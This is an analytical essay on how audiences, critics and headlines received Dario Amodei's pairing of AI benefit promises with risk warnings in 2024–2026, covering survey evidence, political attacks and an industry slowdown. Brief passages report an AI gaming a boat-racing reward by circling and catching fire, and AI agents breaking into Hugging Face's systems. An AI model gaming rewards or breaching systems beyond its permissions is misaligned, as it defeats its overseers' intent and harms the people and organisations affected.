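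The article praising AI in the American experiment was also much shorter than Amodei's essay on the benefits, at 426 words against about 14,000. People who finish the essay have chosen to, and they are probably more interested and better informed than a paid survey panel. Most people see only a headline or a quotation from the essay, and the short texts are a fair test of what reaches them. But a short quotation will usually carry only the promise or only the warning, not the mixture.

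These studies also didn't include legislators, the people Amodei most needs to persuade because he wants laws. Legislators hear from lobbyists, donors and one another as well as from essays. An official who worries about falling behind China may respond to a promise of cures quite differently from a member of a survey panel.

An experiment on his actual question is not hard to design. Researchers could write four versions of one essay: a warning alone, a warning with cures, a warning with a plan for reducing the risk, and a warning with both. They could then put Amodei's name on half of the copies and the name of an academic with no AI company on the rest. That makes eight groups. To have an 80% chance of seeing a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two of them, each group would need

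2 × (2.8/0.1)² ≈ 1,570 people,

or about 12,500 in all. That is only slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

### Calmer readers who still want rules

Until someone runs it, the existing results support different parts of the two hypotheses about Amodei's promises.

The rival hypothesis is that promises weaken warnings, and promises probably do reduce alarm. Johanna's mixed article frightened people less than the fearful one, and praise for AI alone made Americans more willing to support developing it. A reader who has just heard that AI could end most cancer will probably rate the danger somewhat lower than a reader who hasn't.

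People who read praise for AI wanted regulation about as much as people who read nothing, and all three of Johanna's articles raised support for a federal regulator. Being calmer about AI didn't make people noticeably less willing to regulate it. So if Amodei wants regulation more than he wants people to be afraid, his promises may do little to undermine that goal.

There is weaker evidence that promises make warnings more believable. The hopeful article that readers found more credible was about reducing the danger, and so were the statements that made health warnings more effective. These results support the passages where Amodei explains how careful choices can reduce the risk, such as his argument against seeing the outcome as a roll of cosmic dice, but they don't show that his opening paragraphs about medicine help.

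Amodei's promise of cures might still keep people reading who would otherwise stop. That would matter most with doubters, the group that gloomy climate messages pushed away. Several of the officials who decide American AI policy doubt the dangers of AI, and a warning without any promise could make them less willing to act. The climate researchers didn't test whether a promise would prevent that.

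## Who still calls him a doomer

Amodei began his October 2024 essay on AI's benefits by complaining that people took him for a doomer. People still do, but they rarely mean what he means by the word. Few of his critics accuse him of believing that disaster is inevitable, and far more say that he frightens people. Describing the cures he hopes for partly answers the first criticism but does little about the second, because he can expect AI to cure cancer and still frighten people with his warnings.

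### The interview of July 2025

On July 30, 2025, Amodei appeared on the Big Technology podcast with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who told listeners that Amodei had come partly "to fire back at those who call him a doomer", according to The Singju Post's transcript. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei said, as quoted by Lichtenberg, then imitated a critic: "This guy's a doomer. He wants to slow things down." He said he and Anthropic often described AI's benefits better than people who call themselves optimists or accelerationists. He called others doomers too, and described some doomers' arguments that nobody can build AI safely as "nonsense" and "intellectually and morally unserious".

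In July 2025, Amodei imitated critics who called him a doomer, treating "wants to slow things down" as part of the insult. In September 2026, he asked the whole industry to slow down. Anyone who had used "doomer" in that sense could now feel vindicated.

Some of the critics he was answering also had a complaint that his enthusiasm for medicine doesn't address. A spokesperson for Nvidia accused him of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source", meaning rules that would favor companies like Anthropic over models that anyone can download.

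### An essay about optimism and fear

Three months later, another of Anthropic's founders also paired warnings about AI with promises of its benefits. On October 13, Clark (2025) published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He begins with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, people turn on the light and find real creatures, while others spend huge sums to persuade them that they see only clothes.

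Clark calls himself an optimist about how fast the technology will develop and about "our ability to align it", but he also says he is "deeply afraid". One reason is that AI systems develop strange goals. In 2016 he and Amodei wrote about an AI playing a boat-racing video game, which learned to drive in circles and set its boat on fire because that earned more points than finishing the race. Another reason is that AI was starting to help design its own successors. He asks the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

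The next day David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Neither quotation mentions Clark's optimism.

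The case is an imperfect test of Amodei's method, because Clark doesn't promise cures or economic growth. His optimism is mostly a belief that AI will become extremely powerful, which is also why he is afraid. Even his section on optimism is unsettling, comparing AI to a hammer that comes off the factory line and says it is a hammer. He offers some hope that action works, but only in a few lines.

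Sacks wasn't the only reader who focused on the fear in Clark's essay and left out the rest. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), a Bloomberg column, described the essay as being about how Clark was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Lee has no apparent grudge, and his headline attributes the company's troubles to its principles, not to scheming, so Sacks's bad faith can't be the whole explanation. Clark also wrote more about fear, and more vividly, than about anything else in the essay.

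Clark could also have added to Sacks's suspicion when he told his audience that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He was arguing that AI experts should listen to ordinary people before the crisis comes, but a reader who already thinks Anthropic scares people to get laws passed could take the remark as a description of the company's plan.

### Laws, chips and a "feudal warlord"

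Sacks had reasons to attack Anthropic that were unrelated to the balance of Clark's essay. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) lists several. Anthropic had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, and it was the only major AI company to back California's SB 53. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and he criticized the administration's policy on selling chips to China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to sneak in national laws through California.

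Most of these disputes are about policy and loyalty. An essay by Clark only about cures probably would not have settled them, because Anthropic would still have supported SB 53.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owns a stake in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". Elon Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. In Semafor's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that Sacks's accusation was convenient for accelerationists, but judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

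Amodei (2025) answered on October 21 with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, which starts from the principle that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril". He agrees with Vice President JD Vance that people should maximize uses such as "breakthroughs in medicine and disease prevention" and minimize the harmful ones. At the end he again quotes Vance, who said that AI will probably both help and hurt.

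Citing Vance was clever because it let Amodei present his own position as the administration's. Between the references to Vance, Amodei lists a $200 million defense contract, the Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI laws, and SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. In answering the charge of fear-mongering, he mentions AI's benefits but not extinction or loss of control.

In December 2025, Amodei was in Washington trying to mend relations. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* reported that the administration still saw Anthropic as a drag on America's lead over China.

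### Three readers of the risk essay

The risk essay came out the following month. Three early readers took it seriously without calling him a doomer, though they took quite different things from it.

Axios, which had an advance copy of Amodei's essay, called it "Anthropic's warning to the world". Its article was mostly a list of dangers, including terrorists with biological weapons and AI companies that brainwash their own users, with one line on Amodei's optimism. That emphasis was fair, since Amodei subtitled the essay "Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI" and described it as an attempt "to jolt people awake".

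In Fortune, Kahn thought the essay's remedies were more newsworthy than its warnings, which Amodei had been giving for years. He singled out the Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth, the call for a progressive tax that might target AI companies' profits, and the idea that firms could keep paying employees whose work no longer had economic value. He noted that other headlines had focused on the risks, especially Amodei's prediction about entry-level office jobs. Kahn's reading is close to the one Amodei wanted, but even Kahn called the essay an "impassioned prophecy" as well as a marketing message, and Amodei had said he was trying to avoid prophecy.

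Frazier (2026), who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, gave Amodei's risk essay its warmest praise in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, published by Lawfare. He cited it together with the benefits essay as evidence that Amodei's company is conscious of both the positives and the negatives. This is the best example of the pairing working as Amodei intended.

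Amodei's moderation persuaded Frazier, but Frazier took the essay partly as a case for fewer rules and used it against laws he disliked. He applied Amodei's rule about doomerism to lawmakers who had asked him about exaggerated claims, "such as the immediate demise of entire jobs". But Amodei had predicted in the same essay that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, so some of the alarm that Frazier blamed on doomers was close to Amodei's own. Frazier also doubted that exemptions based on revenue, Amodei's main example of careful regulation, spare startups.

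### Asked for better news

In the summer of 2026, critics increasingly asked Amodei to talk about the good side of AI, although he already had. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) covered his June reply to people who accused him of "doom marketing", including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who thought the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs was "ridiculous". The article also says that Amodei had called for a freeze on AI development, but his June essay asked for a much milder measure, independent tests before release.

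In August the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei on the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, for the public's dislike of AI. Baker worried that this dislike was feeding opposition to data centers and called on Amodei to present a more positive image. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes Amodei's unusually long reply on X.

According to Kahn's account, Amodei said that the trouble was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", rather than pointing to his 14,000 words on curing disease. He said AI companies couldn't fix it with "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" and would have to deliver, for instance by actually curing cancer. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of companies like his was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises".

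In 2024 Amodei argued that people need hope as well as fear, but in 2026 he conceded that describing AI's benefits won't win back people who don't trust the companies describing them. Both can be true, since a vision of the benefits may motivate people who already trust him. But his promises would then do little to persuade the people who most dislike AI.

Baker objected to the promises as well as the warnings. He said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". An Anthropic spokesperson called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks found the supposed remark "hubristic" and wrote that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to hand out widely, whereas Sacks's side thinks it is too powerful to leave in a few hands. Promising greater benefits would worsen this dispute, because control of AI matters more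 as AI becomes more capable.

### September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. paddo (2026), a software blogger, collected the posts and reactions in *I Agree With Jacob* and counted 169 million views within five days. Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." On September 12 he published the first pacing essay.

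Altman and Musk backed him the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Hassabis also supported slowing down. Eleven months earlier, Musk had sided with Sacks against Anthropic. Amodei's way of writing about AI hadn't changed much since then, but AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks as a result.

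Others had asked before Amodei did. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, called for tools to deliberately slow AI development. Its first sentence puts "a dramatically better future" before the danger, the order Amodei usually uses. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

By mid-September the heads of several rival companies had taken roughly the same position, and more than a thousand of their staff had come close to it. Trump's allies still chose Amodei as the face of doomerism. Sources told Curi and Caputo that he made an easy foil because of his politics as well as his focus on safety. Another source, close to the administration, called him "the embodiment of an ideology and globalist approach to innovation". His views on AI can't explain why he got the label and Musk didn't. But he wrote the essay that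 the others endorsed, and he had warned the public longer and more often than Altman, so some extra attention was natural.

Sacks argued that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported for the conservative site Townhall in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. This is a reasonable challenge to a company that expects its rivals to carry on if it stops alone. He also told CBS that "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). It would be odd for Anthropic to arrange this just before selling shares, since Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives.

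### Which half the headlines carried

Most people learn of an essay through headlines, and the headlines about the first pacing essay were about the slowdown. Day (2026), in the American Conservative, was titled *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Gulf News ran *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, with a line underneath about rogue agents that could seize the internet. Only the Times of Israel, under the headline *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, used its summary line to report both that Amodei "touts benefits of AI" and that he wants more prudence. Above that headline was Trump's remark that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers.

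Parekh (2026) noted in his newsletter *AI* that Reuters led its coverage of the second pacing essay with Amodei's plan for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Adding the January headlines from Axios, Fortune and Lawfare makes seven, and none mentions a cure, a disease or economic growth, though seven headlines are not a systematic sample.

Editors had good reason to emphasize the warnings, because a chief executive who asks his own industry to slow down is more newsworthy than one who says his product will help people. The benefits made headlines in 2024, when Amodei devoted an essay to them. Someone who read only headlines would have seen him as an enthusiast one year and an alarmist another, without learning that he pairs the two messages.

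Olson (2026) did not think the headlines overstated the danger, and titled her Bloomberg column *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. Amodei himself acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

### Four charges of alarmism

The critics who called Amodei an alarmist that autumn did so for different reasons, and his promises bear on each reason differently.

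In *Alarmist Intelligence*, S. Prasannarajan, a columnist for the Indian magazine Open, says that Amodei wrote the January essay "in the dual roles of optimist and realist". By September the balance had shifted toward warnings, and "what we get in the place of deliverance is doomerism". This was partly because of the idea that AI might end the human race within a decade. The best-known forecast of that kind came from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance above 10%. Readers judge Amodei by what his staff say as well as by what he writes. Prasannarajan also calls the heads of AI companies gods and Amodei a philosopher-king, so the religious language in this case comes from the critic.

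The American writer Andrew Sharp disputes the danger itself. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) argues that people should treat the leaders of AI as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". Sharp responds to Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet by listing earlier alarms. In 2019, Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. In 2025, Amodei warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 20%.

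The GPT-2 example is a fair criticism. The forecast about jobs still has years left, since Amodei allowed up to five. Sharp grants that people like Amodei may be sincere and well-intentioned, but objects to their forecasting record. Amodei's promises could even hurt him on this point, because each promised cure is another forecast that can fail.

Messer (2026), who co-founded the AI software company Collective[i], writes in a Fortune commentary called *The death of humanity* that people call AI dangerous because "being dangerous makes them important". He says the doomers predicted mass unemployment from 2013 to 2023, then switched to extinction when the jobs didn't disappear. His evidence on jobs is solid but limited. American unemployment stayed between 4.3% and 4.5%, and Anthropic's own economists found no detectable overall rise among the workers most exposed to AI.

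The history Messer gives doesn't fit Amodei, though. Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013 and made his best-known prediction about jobs in 2025, the reverse of Messer's order. Although Messer seems to disagree entirely with Amodei about the risks, he also expects "the most magical stretch of history" any generation has lived through, a promise at least as large as Amodei's.

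In a letter of October 5, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, asked how Amodei could invite Americans to put their savings into Anthropic while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno called this an "alarmist approach" and used the name "super intelligence" for AI throughout the letter, as Trump had ordered federal agencies to do. Moreno wanted to hear how the technology could defend Americans against the threats Amodei describes.

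Moreno's letter cites Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Stan's account of the letter doesn't include the 75% chance, from the same answer, that they go "really, really well", but including both figures wouldn't weaken Moreno's question. A prospectus has to persuade investors that the benefits are large and near, and each time Amodei repeats that promise, his warning seems stranger. Amodei's answer is that the danger depends on choices people can still make, but he needs an essay to explain this, much more than the one sentence Moreno needs to ask his question.

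### The accounts behind the backlash

Some of the hostility came from people with money or office at stake. Johnston (2026) examined it in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the Substack newsletter Model Republic. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, found dozens of accounts that kept attacking people who warn about AI, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and another tied AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked just after Coxon's resignation.

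Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the government. Johnston names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the All-In podcast, and the White House. Andreessen Horowitz pays for some of this political advocacy. He also names loud critics with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who think safety fears are industry hype.

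Johnston shows who was posting the attacks, and that many came from people with an interest in avoiding regulation. He offers much less evidence about whether anyone coordinated them. His keywords picked out accounts that were already making these attacks, so his figures can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. The spike right after the most-read resignation in the industry's history could also have happened without an organizer. Johnston himself wants AI regulated, and he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises. He does acknowledge that groups warning about AI are also well funded and deserve the same suspicion.

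He adds that these arguments long predated September, and Sacks's attack on Clark the previous October supports this. The industry's money seems to have amplified an existing complaint. In the risk essay, Amodei blamed the earlier backlash on sensational voices. The new backlash followed both a sensational post and his own sober essay within four days, so we can't tell which one set it off, but the accounts Johnston tracked had an interest in opposing either.

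### Politics, events and prose

When Amodei published his November plan, Sacks again objected to the cost of rules. The plan would apply safety requirements to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Leading models use about 100 times as many (10²⁷), so Sacks said the rules would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In August, Amodei had said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favor smaller ones. Sacks's objection is about where to set the threshold, and it would be worth answering even if everyone agreed on the danger.

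Since October 2025, Sacks's main charge has been regulatory capture or something close to it. He made it in response to Clark's frightening speech, a reply about trust and cures, and a plan for a law. If his objection depended on Amodei's tone, it should have varied more.

Events explain most of the rest. The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation came shortly before the industry's leaders changed their position, and Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the previous year. That polling measures attention and doesn't measure whether people trust Amodei more or less than Altman or Huang. Testing Amodei's diagnosis of a "crisis of trust" would require repeated polls with the same question about each of them.

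Amodei's promises haven't stopped people who wanted to call him a doomer, but they do seem to have helped with readers who had no quarrel with him. Frazier trusted him partly because he had written both essays. When Curi and Caputo gave the other side of the story about the White House memo, they mentioned that he had "touted the benefits of AI".

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, while Trump's advisers remain in their posts. If legislators then stop calling Amodei a doomer but the White House continues to, and his writing hasn't changed, party politics will be the most likely explanation for the difference.
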